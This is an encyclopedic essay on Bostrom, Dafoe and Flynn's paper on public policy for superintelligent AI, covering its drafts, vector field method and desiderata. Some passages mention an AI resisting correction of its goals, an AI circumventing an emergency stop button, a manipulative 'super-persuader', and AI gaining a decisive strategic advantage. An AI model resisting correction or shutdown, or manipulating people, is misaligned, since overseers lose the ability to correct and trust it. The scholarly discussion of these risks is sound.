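# Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on Public Policy for Superintelligent AI: The Paper, Its Drafts and What Followed

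## The 2016 working paper and Bostrom's growing interest in governance

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, is about what good public policy would have to achieve if machines far more capable than humans were on the way. Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Dafoe is a political scientist, and Flynn worked with them on AI policy. The three circulated a first version as a working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016). They rewrote it in 2018 around a method they called a "vector field", and Oxford University Press published the result in 2020 in S. Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

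The paper lists twelve desiderata, or properties that a good policy should have, and proposes no treaty, agency or law. People read it as groundwork for long-term AI policy. Oxford also treated it that way in a case study for the 2021 REF, the national assessment of research at UK universities. The case study listed the chapter among the research underlying Oxford's impact, together with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper on openness.

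### The basic concepts

Bostrom and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and could transform technology and the economy quickly. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) had already ruled out the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever in only one narrow domain, and corporations, which are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. In the policy paper's scenario, cheap machines can replace almost all human labor, including scientific research. Early versions may quickly build better ones, and economic growth could speed up by several orders of magnitude. The three authors cited surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but they assumed without argument that superintelligence would arrive this century.

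An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its permanence separates it from other disasters. Bostrom (2002) defined the term in *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but classed it as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or a moral code that enforces itself through its followers. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, for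 example by stopping an arms race. The drawback is that a bad singleton has no neighbors to correct it, whereas a state that ruins its own economy may lose people to its neighbors or learn from their example.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder determine the world's future. An actor with such a lead could impose a singleton, although a singleton could also arise by agreement. People disputed from the start whether one AI project could get that far ahead. Katja Grace (2014) opened a discussion of the idea on the web forum LessWrong with *Superintelligence 7*. One participant pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and another replied that many local rebels had joined them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote there that a billion-dollar team whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than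 the world's militaries. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities jumped rapidly. The speed of progress therefore matters a great deal, because gradual progress gives rivals and governments time to respond.

### What Bostrom had argued before 2016

The 2003 essay was mostly about the goals that designers should give a superintelligence. Bostrom reasoned that the first one might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it, so its initial top goal would matter enormously. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, so a machine that starts out friendly has reason to stay that way, while one whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to resist correction.

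In the essay, Bostrom also held that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. If these were vast enough, the exact division would matter less than making sure everybody got something, since even a tiny share could give someone a very long and very good life. He considered it a failure if the creators built a machine to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

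Bostrom argued that it would be safer to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. In the reverse order, humanity would have to survive nanotechnology and then face superintelligence as well. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but he did not discuss which institutions would ensure that care.

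*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) made these ideas widely known. It focuses on the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage explained how two of Bostrom's claims combine to make the problem hard. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The second is that agents with very different final goals would still find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources. If both are true, a very capable machine with a carelessly chosen goal could be catastrophic even if no one designed it to do harm.

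The book's last chapters turn to society and already contain themes of the later policy work. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a post from the LessWrong reading group on the book, Bostrom modeled a race in which each team's performance depends on its capability, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. If the winner takes most of the gains, a team can improve its chances by cutting precautions, which gives its rivals reason to do the same. In the simplest version of the model, teams spend nothing on safety. The post corrects this by noting that a winner also wants to avoid a disaster, so teams would often spend too little instead. Brundage, in comments in the same post, added that safety and capability might support each other, for instance if consumers reward ethical companies.

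Bostrom's remedy was collaboration between projects, which would weaken the race, allow more sharing of safety ideas and spread the benefits more evenly. He thought compromise might be easier than people expect, because each extra unit of resources is worth less to someone who already has plenty. He also saw an advantage in starting early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. In the meantime, he proposed a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Brundage found this part of the book clear but fairly abstract. For example, Bostrom had stressed collaboration without suggesting how to bring about cross-investment between AI companies in a competitive market.

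Bostrom's interests widened from 2016. Questions that had filled the closing chapters of a book about machine goals became the subject of separate papers, and he now wrote for states, companies and investors as well as for designers. This work is commonly described as a move toward governance, but he did not give up an earlier position. He had already written about fair shares in 2003, world order in 2005 and racing in 2014, and he continued to treat control as a central problem. He had not turned against the technology either. In July 2016 he told the Financial Times, in *Artificial intelligence* (2016), that it would be "a tragedy" if superintelligence were never developed.

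### The research centers

Money and staff for this work came in 2015, when $1.5 million of the $10 million Elon Musk had given for AI safety research went to a center under Bostrom. Revathi Kumar (2016) described the project in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, written for the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that ran the grants. The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center was to be a joint Oxford-Cambridge body developing policies for governments and industry leaders to enact. Its founders cited nuclear fission, where policy had often come after the technology. They wrote that safety strategies might take decades to implement, so work on them had to begin before general AI was feasible.

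The center's main research program became the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. Dafoe divided its questions into three groups: how the technology could develop, how states and companies would pursue their own interests in it, and what arrangements could govern advanced AI well. In 2018 the work continued as the Centre for the Governance of AI, with Dafoe as director.

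Kumar's page is dated September 2016, but parts of it describe events from 2018. Its list of ongoing projects looks older. It lists Dafoe as a Yale professor writing a paper with Bostrom on "desiderata for AI outcomes". In a separate entry, Flynn is helping Dafoe set up a research group on the global politics of AI, with topics including great-power peace and international investment. This suggests that Bostrom and Dafoe began the paper and that Flynn joined them. The title page of the 2018 text lists all three under the same affiliation, with no division of credit.

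In *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, Ben Pace guessed that Bostrom was starting a policy group with Dafoe at its head and wrote down what his book implied for policy as an obvious starting point, without expecting the list to be complete. The dates fit this hypothesis, and so does the paper's overlap with the last chapters of the book.

### The companion paper on openness

In his other governance paper of that year, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) asked a narrower question, whether it would be good for the world if AI developers shared more. OpenAI had just launched with openness as part of its identity. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and scientific ideas. He thanked Dafoe for comments and Flynn for help with several parts of the manuscript. The paper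 appeared first as an FHI technical report and then in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017.

Bostrom thought openness would be beneficial in the short term. Code and knowledge cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing them lets more people use existing techniques. The medium term was harder to judge, because a general rule in favor of openness could reduce the profits that pay for research. A single developer becoming more open would still plausibly speed up progress, and Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm over that period.

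Besides the control problem, Bostrom identified a second long-term problem, which he called the political problem. This is how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. Openness affects both problems, mainly by making the race to develop AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. Suppose that a working system needs six more months of safety work. A developer with a large lead can do the work and stay ahead, but in a close race a careful team that stops to do it may lose the lead to a careless one. Safety methods that reduce performance create the same difficulty. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer far ahead of its rivals can use it without losing the lead.

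The political effects were more mixed. A close race makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI, which was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for openness. It also makes a singleton less likely. Bostrom thought the lack of one could be catastrophic, because a world of many independent powers might be unable to contain a weapon that is cheap to build and very costly to defend against. He doubted that having many AI systems would keep any one of them in check. Systems built on shared code might share the same flaw, and competition among humans had done little to protect the other hominid species.

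How to weigh these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the human population dies each year, so on a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist, bringing superintelligence forward even slightly could matter a great deal. If future generations count equally, the total existential risk matters more, and Bostrom judged that the tighter race would probably increase it. His main conclusion was therefore that nearly any form of openness looks desirable in the near term, but openness about science and source code could become dangerous as superintelligence approaches.

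Bostrom was more willing to recommend openness about safety techniques and a project's goals. Developers might also publish freely now and restrict publication later, but he pointed out that a policy of openness they can reverse doesn't credibly commit them to sharing the eventual benefits. That commitment was one of the best reasons for openness.

### What the 2016 draft set out to do

The policy paper covered much more ground and went less deeply into any one choice. The surviving bibliographic record of the draft is for version 3.4. In its abstract, the authors wrote that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". They planned to identify distinctive features of the transition to an era of machine intelligence and derive from them a matching set of desiderata, or considerations that should get more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy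 contexts.

The claim is comparative. A consideration belongs on such a list because the transition makes it more important than usual, so something can matter a great deal in all policy-making and still not qualify. A critic can therefore deny that the transition would have the feature in question, or accept that it would but deny that this gives policy-makers a reason to change their priorities.

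Bostrom and colleagues addressed the draft to states, AI companies, investors and NGOs, and said that finding concrete policies to satisfy the desiderata would take more work. Two years later, Jade Leung, a researcher in the program, told the Future of Life Institute that the team still did not have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", given how uncertain the problem was.

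The evidence for the body of the draft, as opposed to its aims, comes from Pace's notes, which compare it with the 2018 text. Pace found the largest changes in the method and in the demands on the policy process. He also noted significant rewriting in the opening, but he had spent only six to eight hours on the whole post and did not compare the versions section by section. His comparison therefore shows whether material in the 2018 text predates the rewrite only for the changes he names.

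## The 2018 rewrite, its method and its demands on the policy process

### What changed between the drafts

The paper has had three titles. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released the working paper in December 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. They later shortened this to *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, which a footnote in the 2018 text gives as the previous title, and then changed it to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*. The heading of Pace's post combines the second title with the subtitle of the third, so they probably added the subtitle before they dropped "desiderata".

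The abstract became more cautious. In 2016 Bostrom and colleagues had called superintelligence plausible within decades or a century, but in 2018 they wrote of a "speculative prospect" and a "hypothetical policy context". The change doesn't show that they had lost confidence in the idea, since a footnote in the 2018 text still reports a view among machine-learning researchers that superintelligence has a 75 percent chance of following within 30 years of human-level AI. They were asking readers to accept less, and wrote that anyone convinced that an assumption was mistaken could treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise.

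In the 2018 version, Bostrom and colleagues also argued that the paper should interest people with different aims because of its "focus on directional normative change", which is the vector field method. The 2016 abstract had only listed the intended audience. In the published chapter's abstract, they keep almost the same wording as in 2018 but also name the four groups of desiderata: efficiency, allocation, population and process.

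The evidence for changes in the body of the paper is still Pace's partial comparison in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. He reported that the authors had only "lightly alluded to" the vector field in 2016. He wondered whether they expanded it because early readers kept trying to fit the paper into "standard value talk", a phrase he associated with the economist Robin Hanson.

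The other large change was in the last group of desiderata. In 2016 it was headed "Mode" and held only "Responsibility and wisdom". By 2018 it was headed "Process" and held three desiderata. The name of one still includes "wisdom", but none includes "responsibility". Pace told people who knew the first draft that the "Process" section was the main one to re-read.

### How the vector field works

States, companies and individuals want different things from the future. To handle this, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's policy priorities, whatever those priorities are now. They did not take either of the familiar approaches, which are to argue for one moral or political standard, or to assume one or more standards and work out what follows from each.

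Suppose someone thinks states should today give emphasis X to a goal such as economic equality. Under Y, the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence, that person should give the goal emphasis f_Y(X). This can be pictured as a vector field, which attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a moral or political position, and the arrow shows which way Y should shift it.

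Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that two planners rate the importance of equality out of 10. One gives it 1 and the other gives it 6. If Y adds 2 to every rating, then f_Y(X) = X + 2, and the planners move to 3 and 8. Both ratings have risen, but they still differ by 5, so the method does not settle the planners' dispute about justice.

Under a different function, Y might only give people a reason to rate equality at 3 or higher, in which case the first planner would rise to 3 and the second would stay at 6. The function might also change what the goal means. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that under Y, some dimensions of economic inequality could become irrelevant while others became more important than they are today.

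Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn described the vector field as metaphorical or qualitative and put no numbers on X or f, so the arrows show direction but not magnitude. When two desiderata point in opposite directions, as fast progress and low turbulence might, the method does not determine which should take priority.

The method works only if f is fairly simple. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table", a list with one entry per ideology and no pattern among them. Analysts would then have to go back to defending one standard or examining several separately. Pace took this to mean that the paper makes sense only if facts matter separately from values, and he found it funny that anyone needed to write that down.

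A reader of his post rightly replied that the condition is stricter, because the facts also have to matter to people in a shared way. If one person thinks mostly about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may affect their views in barely related ways. Suppose machines take over most paid work. A generous income for everyone might satisfy the first person, while the second might worry more about what people lose when nobody needs their labor. They agree on the facts, but it takes a further argument to show that they should want policy to move in the same direction.

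In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues added a test of universalizability. To be listed, advice had to be desirable when everyone follows it, as well as fit a clear pattern across ideologies. Suppose the special circumstances gave actors A and B more reason than usual to harm each other. One could summarize the pattern as "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but Bostrom and colleagues left out such advice because nobody would want everyone to follow it.

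This rule is sensible for a list of what good policy should achieve, but it makes the list a poor guide to what rivals will do. For example, a government might have a strong incentive to sabotage a foreign AI project, but the list would not include it.

### The demands on the policy process

The process desiderata set out how people should make the decisions that lead to the outcomes that the other nine describe, such as safe AI and widely shared benefits.

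Many of the older assumptions built into a government's institutions, habits and culture could stop applying when it faces superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues therefore wanted whoever governs the transition to be unusually good at reasoning from first principles instead of relying on custom. They also wanted wisdom, because decisions might depend on unsettled philosophical, strategic or religious questions. They admitted that wisdom is difficult to operationalize and defined it as "the ability to reliably get the most important things at least approximately right". It includes enough humility to abandon a catastrophically mistaken plan.

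The same desideratum includes technical understanding. Expert advisers can supply some of it, but somebody has to choose the right experts, listen to them and understand what they say. A decision-maker who cannot follow a technical argument has to treat AI as a black box and has no good way to respond when accredited experts contradict one another. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn allowed the governing agency to be an individual or a collective, centralized or distributed, so a parliament, a commission or a single ruler could qualify in principle. The paper contains no measure of whether any of them is wise enough.

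One commenter on Pace's post doubted that the law could reach this standard. The commenter called the law "blind to safety" and imagined an inspector with a checklist requiring every AI project to have an emergency stop button, written by someone who had never considered that an AI might circumvent the button. The commenter also argued that dangerous teams would be hard to spot, because they too would produce long mathematical papers and talk a lot about safety, and that deterrence would fail, because a developer who expects either immortality or extinction within five years has little reason to fear prison.

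Part of this argument depends on the commenter's view that governments lack the money and glamour to attract talented people, but governments could change that. The more serious difficulty is that teams are inventing safety methods as they go, so even a talented inspector may have no settled knowledge to apply. This is a good reason to want technical understanding in government, but it also suggests that hiring experts will not be enough.

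The transition might also move faster than governments normally act, leaving far too little time to negotiate, ratify and implement a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues therefore thought it might be desirable to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements at short notice. They called this desideratum speed and decisiveness, and added in parentheses that an alternative would be the capacity to slow development enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up.

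These are very different requests. Fast decisions need an authority that can act without the usual consultation, while slowing development needs some control over every project that might otherwise race ahead. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accepted either and did not compare their dangers. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency override mechanisms tend to become normal and expand. Rost was discussing people's power to override an AI that governs them, but the warning applies equally to officials who gain the power to rewrite constitutions quickly.

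The last process desideratum, adaptability, is the capacity to change rules, norms and laws to fit the new situation. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated it with voluntary consent, which makes many actions acceptable that would otherwise be wrong or illegal. They imagined a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal. If such a system existed, someone's agreement to a deal would no longer be good evidence that the deal was acceptable.

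Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn proposed stronger protections, like those that already exist for children and for adults with cognitive impairments. Consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI advisor, or if an "AI guardian" approved the transaction. But a person who cannot judge the super-persuader's arguments may be unable to judge the guardian's either. Rost describes a similar problem in delegation generally. Legislatures can delegate to central banks because they can monitor the banks and take the power back, but a far more capable agent would understand its supervisors much better than they understood it.

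Their other example was political participation. It brings more information into decisions and ensures that they reflect more people's interests, and some people value it for its own sake. In a footnote they added that it may also make decisions look legitimate. A superintelligence might gather the information on its own and learn people's preferences from their behavior, including how those preferences were likely to change. Participation might keep its intrinsic value, or people might come to find it "quaint and perverse" to want a part in politics when their interventions only made the results worse.

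Bostrom and colleagues said they were using consent and participation to illustrate a general point, not making specific claims about them. Some norms might need more protection than before, while others might need to be reinterpreted or abandoned. For example, a life sentence that is just today may be unjust if medicine greatly extends life. Researchers in most basic sciences celebrate openness and curiosity, but AI researchers may also have to consider the strategic effects of what they find.

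The desideratum gives policy-makers who accept it little guidance beyond being ready for change, since it doesn't specify which change to make. The authors would strengthen the protections around consent, while participation might lose some of its justification.

### How neutral the method is

Bostrom and colleagues claimed only to be "somewhat neutral". They looked for agreement among commonly held views and among the private interests of "influential actors", then described the desiderata as serving "widely shared" preferences. People with unusual values, or without influence, therefore have less effect on the list. The universalizability test removes advice that would help one actor at another's expense. They also selected circumstances with similar implications for many positions, so some of the agreement among ideologies comes from that selection. The method is neutral among a range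 of fairly ordinary views, and choosing that range is itself a judgment about values, though this doesn't make the desiderata wrong.

Even ordinary views can shift in opposite directions as AI becomes more capable. Someone who values voting because it produces good decisions has reason to care about it less once a machine makes better ones. Philip Pettit, a political theorist whose work Rost discusses, defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity for arbitrary interference, whether or not they use it. On this definition, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions. A follower of Pettit would therefore want to protect citizens' control more strongly as AI improved. These opposite responses to the same circumstances are a small example of the lookup-table problem. Both people could agree that norms should be adaptable,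 but only because agreeing to that does not settle how the norms should change.

Rost regards the vector field paper as the closest earlier work to a theory of how a superintelligence might legitimately govern, but objects that it specifies no necessary conditions and does not classify the ways governance can fail. A desideratum is a reason to want more of something but sets no minimum, so nobody can reject a proposal using the list alone.

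Rost instead set six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the governing agent, and judged a proposal inadequate if it failed any one of them. An AI with binding but limited authority over people failed four. This approach gives clearer verdicts, but it required Rost to commit to particular theories of legitimacy and freedom. Rost also concedes that comparable unelected institutions, such as central banks, do not satisfy all six requirements perfectly.

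### Whether the advice would fit any technological revolution

Pace had a different doubt. He thought the technical details of AI mattered most for efficiency and population, and expected the sections on allocation and process to apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial and agricultural ones. He had once asked himself what he would do just before the industrial revolution, and turbulence, redistribution and adaptability had seemed natural concerns then too. He meant this only partly as a criticism. He had believed that sensible progress on AI policy required a detailed understanding of the technology, and the paper persuaded him that some progress was possible without it.

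Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar point in a review of Liao's collection, arguing that governments already face problems of allocation, population, complex policy decisions and rapid social change, "singularity or not". Symons thought parts of the chapter arguably relied on unrealistic predictions of imminent superintelligence, although the authors had assumed only that it would arrive this century. Symons still found the scenario useful as a philosophical fable, much as early modern political philosophers had found the idea of a state of nature useful.

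The definition of special circumstances answers much of this. A circumstance qualifies if it is unique to superintelligence or if Bostrom and colleagues expected it to appear there "in unusual ways or to unusual degrees". The industrial revolution also upset laws and institutions, but over generations, so governments had time to pass bad reforms and replace them. Governments have always needed the ability to decide quickly, but it would matter much more if a comparable change took only a few years. Some of the cases under adaptability also differ in kind, since steam power never threatened to make consent meaningless or to replace the judgment of voters.

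The pace of the transition still partly explains the paper's demands on the policy process. If the transition took fifty years, the case for speed and decisiveness would be much weaker, though the case for technical understanding would hardly change. Bostrom and colleagues compared superintelligence with ordinary policy-making, not with earlier revolutions, and they did not estimate how much faster or larger the changes to government would be.

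## What the paper asks for on efficiency, allocation and population

The nine desiderata about outcomes rest on different values, so a reader can consistently accept the argument for one and reject the argument for another.

### Efficiency

An outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Almost everyone wants to avoid such waste in ordinary times. The efficiency desiderata cover the cases where superintelligence would make the loss from it unusually large.

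Bostrom and colleagues wanted expeditious progress because there is so much to gain. A superintelligence could quickly bring technology close to the limits of what is feasible. It might stop aging, improve health and enrich experience, and it could send self-replicating spacecraft to other stars. They cited estimates that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are within reach if no other civilization exists, with resources for something like 10^35 human lives or perhaps 10^58 digital minds. They wanted policies that make it very likely that people eventually develop safe superintelligence and use it to create wealth, soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of the benefits.

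How much weight to give "eventually" and "soon" depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. He still concluded that a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization could flourish for one billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years, far longer than a few decades. Someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against deaths from aging during the delay.

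A person who hopes to live for centuries has a self-interested reason to want superintelligence before they die. But Bostrom and colleagues conceded in a footnote that someone who cares little about distant years might prefer to postpone it until they are "at death's door", since its arrival could bring a brief peak of danger. Fewer people therefore want the benefits early than want them eventually.

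AI safety is easier to defend across ideologies, because hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct. Critics are more likely to dispute the probability of extinction, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thought would plausibly not be very small. They asked for techniques that make superintelligent AI behave as intended "without excessive cost, delay, or performance penalty". They also asked for conditions that encourage developers to use the best techniques, since a hurried team might skip them. To compare policies, they suggested estimating how much effort each would direct to safety, adjusted for quality. Judging quality in advance would be hard, because it requires knowing which research will reduce the risk.

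Conditional stabilization is probably the most contentious of the nine. It addresses disasters that nobody wants but that parties could cause by acting separately. Superintelligence might lead to a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. Developers racing to be first might neglect safety. Countries that protect digital workers from exploitation might lose business to countries that don't.

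Bostrom and colleagues wanted to ensure that drastic measures would be taken in time if such a failure would otherwise end in catastrophe. They said some actor might need to be able to establish a singleton, impose intensive global surveillance, or strictly suppress dangerous technology or scientific knowledge. They also mentioned milder steps, such as improving existing global institutions and practicing on today's coordination problems. But they thought preventing catastrophe could mean preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, to use if necessary.

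The condition covers only the use of these measures, but somebody has to build the capacity for them beforehand, and it will exist even if the catastrophe never threatens. The authors did not specify who would judge that the moment had come, or how the world would take the power back afterwards. Their argument should persuade people who would give up much liberty or national independence to prevent extinction. It is weaker for anyone who expects rulers to abuse the capacity, since a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. Pace thought global surveillance seemed "terrible on the face of it" and wondered whether there were more granular ways to think about it.

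Bostrom used the phrase "conditional stabilization" before the 2018 text, listing it as a "desired property" in his January 2017 slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He probably showed the slides at the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* meeting, whose program lists him among the speakers on governance and ethics.

The 2018 text also cites a paper that Bostrom was still preparing. In the finished version, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argued that surveillance would not be enough, because a state that could perfectly enforce its own rules would still need other states to adopt them. A general ability to stabilize the world would therefore require both extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He wrote that he would say almost nothing about the potential downsides, but that this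 did not mean the objections were weak.

Non-turbulence is a milder demand that the path avoid excessive losses from chaos and conflict. Very rapid change could break existing agreements and make long-range planning harder. A government might rush through bad regulation, or good regulation might be out of date before it took effect. International institutions would be more exposed than governments because they are weaker and slower. Most people who depend on stable agreements have reason to want non-turbulence, though revolutionaries who see the existing order as the problem have less reason to.

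### Allocation

Bostrom and colleagues argued for universal benefit using the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds superintelligence, she faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else, without having agreed to it. They argued that fairness therefore entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. The same applies to everyone who is alive at the transition to superintelligence or whom it could harm.

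They generalized this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policy-makers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, based on the probability of harm. Compensating people only after the harm happens often fails, because the victim may be dead or the person responsible may be unable to pay. After human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate, so any payment has to come in the outcomes where the gamble succeeds.

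The three authors also saw how the principle could backfire. Charging innovators for the harm they might do, without rewarding them for the benefits to others, can create worse incentives than doing neither. Suppose an experiment would earn its sponsor $500,000, impose $1 million of expected harm on bystanders and give other people $3 million worth of useful knowledge. The experiment is worth doing overall, but a sponsor who must pay for the harm and gets nothing for the knowledge will cancel it.

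The case for universal benefit depends on fairness, as the authors acknowledged, and an actor who gives fairness no weight can ignore it. It also doesn't answer the stricter objection that nobody may risk a stranger's life without permission. Someone who holds that view will not accept a share of the benefits as a substitute for being asked.

Epsilon-magnanimity is named after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity. It depends on the prospect of enormous wealth. Bostrom and colleagues imagined an economy so large that 5 percent of GDP could give every human $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and other goods. Their calculation covers only the income, which for 7.6 billion people comes to $304 trillion a year, or 5 percent of about $6 quadrillion.

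World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. It would therefore have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or roughly six doublings. GDP per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. Robin Hanson estimated that the economy could double every year or even every month once software emulations of human brains exist. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years. Pace wrote that 0.00001 percent of GDP might pay for the same income, but that would require an economy 500,000 times larger than the one in the paper's example.

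Wealth on this scale changes which differences in generosity matter. If a poor state gives away 0.1 percent of its GDP, the effect on the world is small. If an extremely rich state does so, it might end poverty everywhere, and raising the figure to 10 percent might add little. Bostrom and colleagues made the same point about a planner who cares mostly about consumers and very slightly about animals. In a poor economy, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. At some level of wealth, even slight concern for animals is enough to justify discouraging it, while a planner with no such concern would have no reason to do so however rich the economy became.

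The authors concluded that, with this much wealth, preventing altruism from falling to zero is more important than raising its average. They wanted a wide range of values to be satisfied once this takes only a minute fraction of total resources, provided that people object to doing so mainly because of the cost. The argument appeals to anyone with a cheap but neglected cause, and to rulers who are unsure which moral view is correct, since they can accommodate several views at little expense.

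Symons observed that ordinary economic growth arguably also affects what rich countries owe their poorer neighbors. That is true, but growth of 50 to 75 times would remove most of the usual excuse that helping is too expensive. A more serious limit is that some values can always be furthered with more resources. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would always have a use for another galaxy. Someone who cares about equality itself will not be satisfied if a state gives away 0.1 percent and keeps the rest, because the gap between rich and poor could be wider than ever. Values that other people oppose on principle get no protection.

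Continuity concerns two ways in which a transition could upset the distribution of wealth and power. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequal, and at the extreme one person owns and controls everything. Permutation means that people's future positions depend less on their present ones. If the richest and poorest people in a country swapped fortunes, there would be permutation without an increase in concentration.

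Bostrom and colleagues did not predict either outcome, but thought extreme versions more likely than usual. Machines that replace workers would shift income from wages to capital, which is less evenly distributed. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated security could let a regime survive without public or elite support, so its members could keep more for themselves. Rapid change could ruin established firms while enriching people who made lucky bets. Investors could protect themselves by diversifying, but they cannot easily buy into a secret startup, and by the time a new industry is visible they may have missed most of its growth.

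Bostrom had argued in 2014 for making bargains early, before anyone knows who will gain most. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn connected this to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. They thought most actors would gain from an insurance-like scheme that shares the winnings, since extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty.

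The authors argued that power works in a similar way. Most people would rather be sure of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference shows that additional power is worth less to them than the power they have first. This supports guaranteed rights and a fairly wide distribution of power.

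Continuity therefore requires enough order and institutional stability for people to make such bargains, including social safety nets, as well as limits on unnecessary concentration and permutation. The insurance argument can persuade people who aren't altruistic, but only while they are uncertain of the outcome. A company that becomes confident of winning has less reason to join the scheme, and someone who wants power for its own sake may prefer the gamble from the start.

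### Population

The population desiderata concern new beings, especially digital minds that matter for their own sake. Such minds might run at different speeds, live indefinitely, be easy to copy, and have goals that others can edit precisely.

Bostrom and colleagues gave four reasons why mind crime could become a serious problem. Digital minds would be new objects of moral concern, and officials might find the idea of protecting them silly, as many people once found laws against cruelty to animals. The minds might be invisible, running inside a processor with no face or voice to show distress. It could be unclear what counts as mistreatment, because a digital mind might interpret a stimulus quite differently from a human or an animal. Digital minds could also be so cheap to create that one person could cause suffering on a vast scale in a short time.

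Developers might mistreat sentient digital minds by accident, well before superintelligence. They often generate many agents while training machine-learning systems, for example by setting versions of a program against one another. The authors thought it quite unclear how sophisticated such agents could become before some of them were sentient, and they wanted governance that avoids or minimizes the mistreatment of sentient digital minds. This concern could outweigh most others for people who think machines could be sentient and who care about suffering wherever it occurs, since the great majority of all minds might eventually be digital. People who believe that no machine can be sentient would see almost no reason in it to change policy.

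Familiar rights would not always fit digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a digital person whom others can restart from a saved copy, so leaving a bad situation once does not guarantee escape. It therefore raises the possibility of a right to leave permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that society might have to restrict an AI's freedom of thought, because an AI might imagine a suffering person in such detail that it created a suffering mind. Enforcing that restriction would require somebody to monitor what AIs think.

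Developed countries commonly let people have as many children as they can and support children whose parents fail to provide for them. This population policy would collapse if parents could copy digital children at will. A population that doubled every day would grow from one mind to more than a billion in 30 days. Bostrom and colleagues saw a dilemma between controlling reproduction and risking a Malthusian outcome, in which average income falls close to subsistence. Vast numbers of minds might then get only the resources they needed to work, work as hard as possible and be terminated once they stopped being cost-effective.

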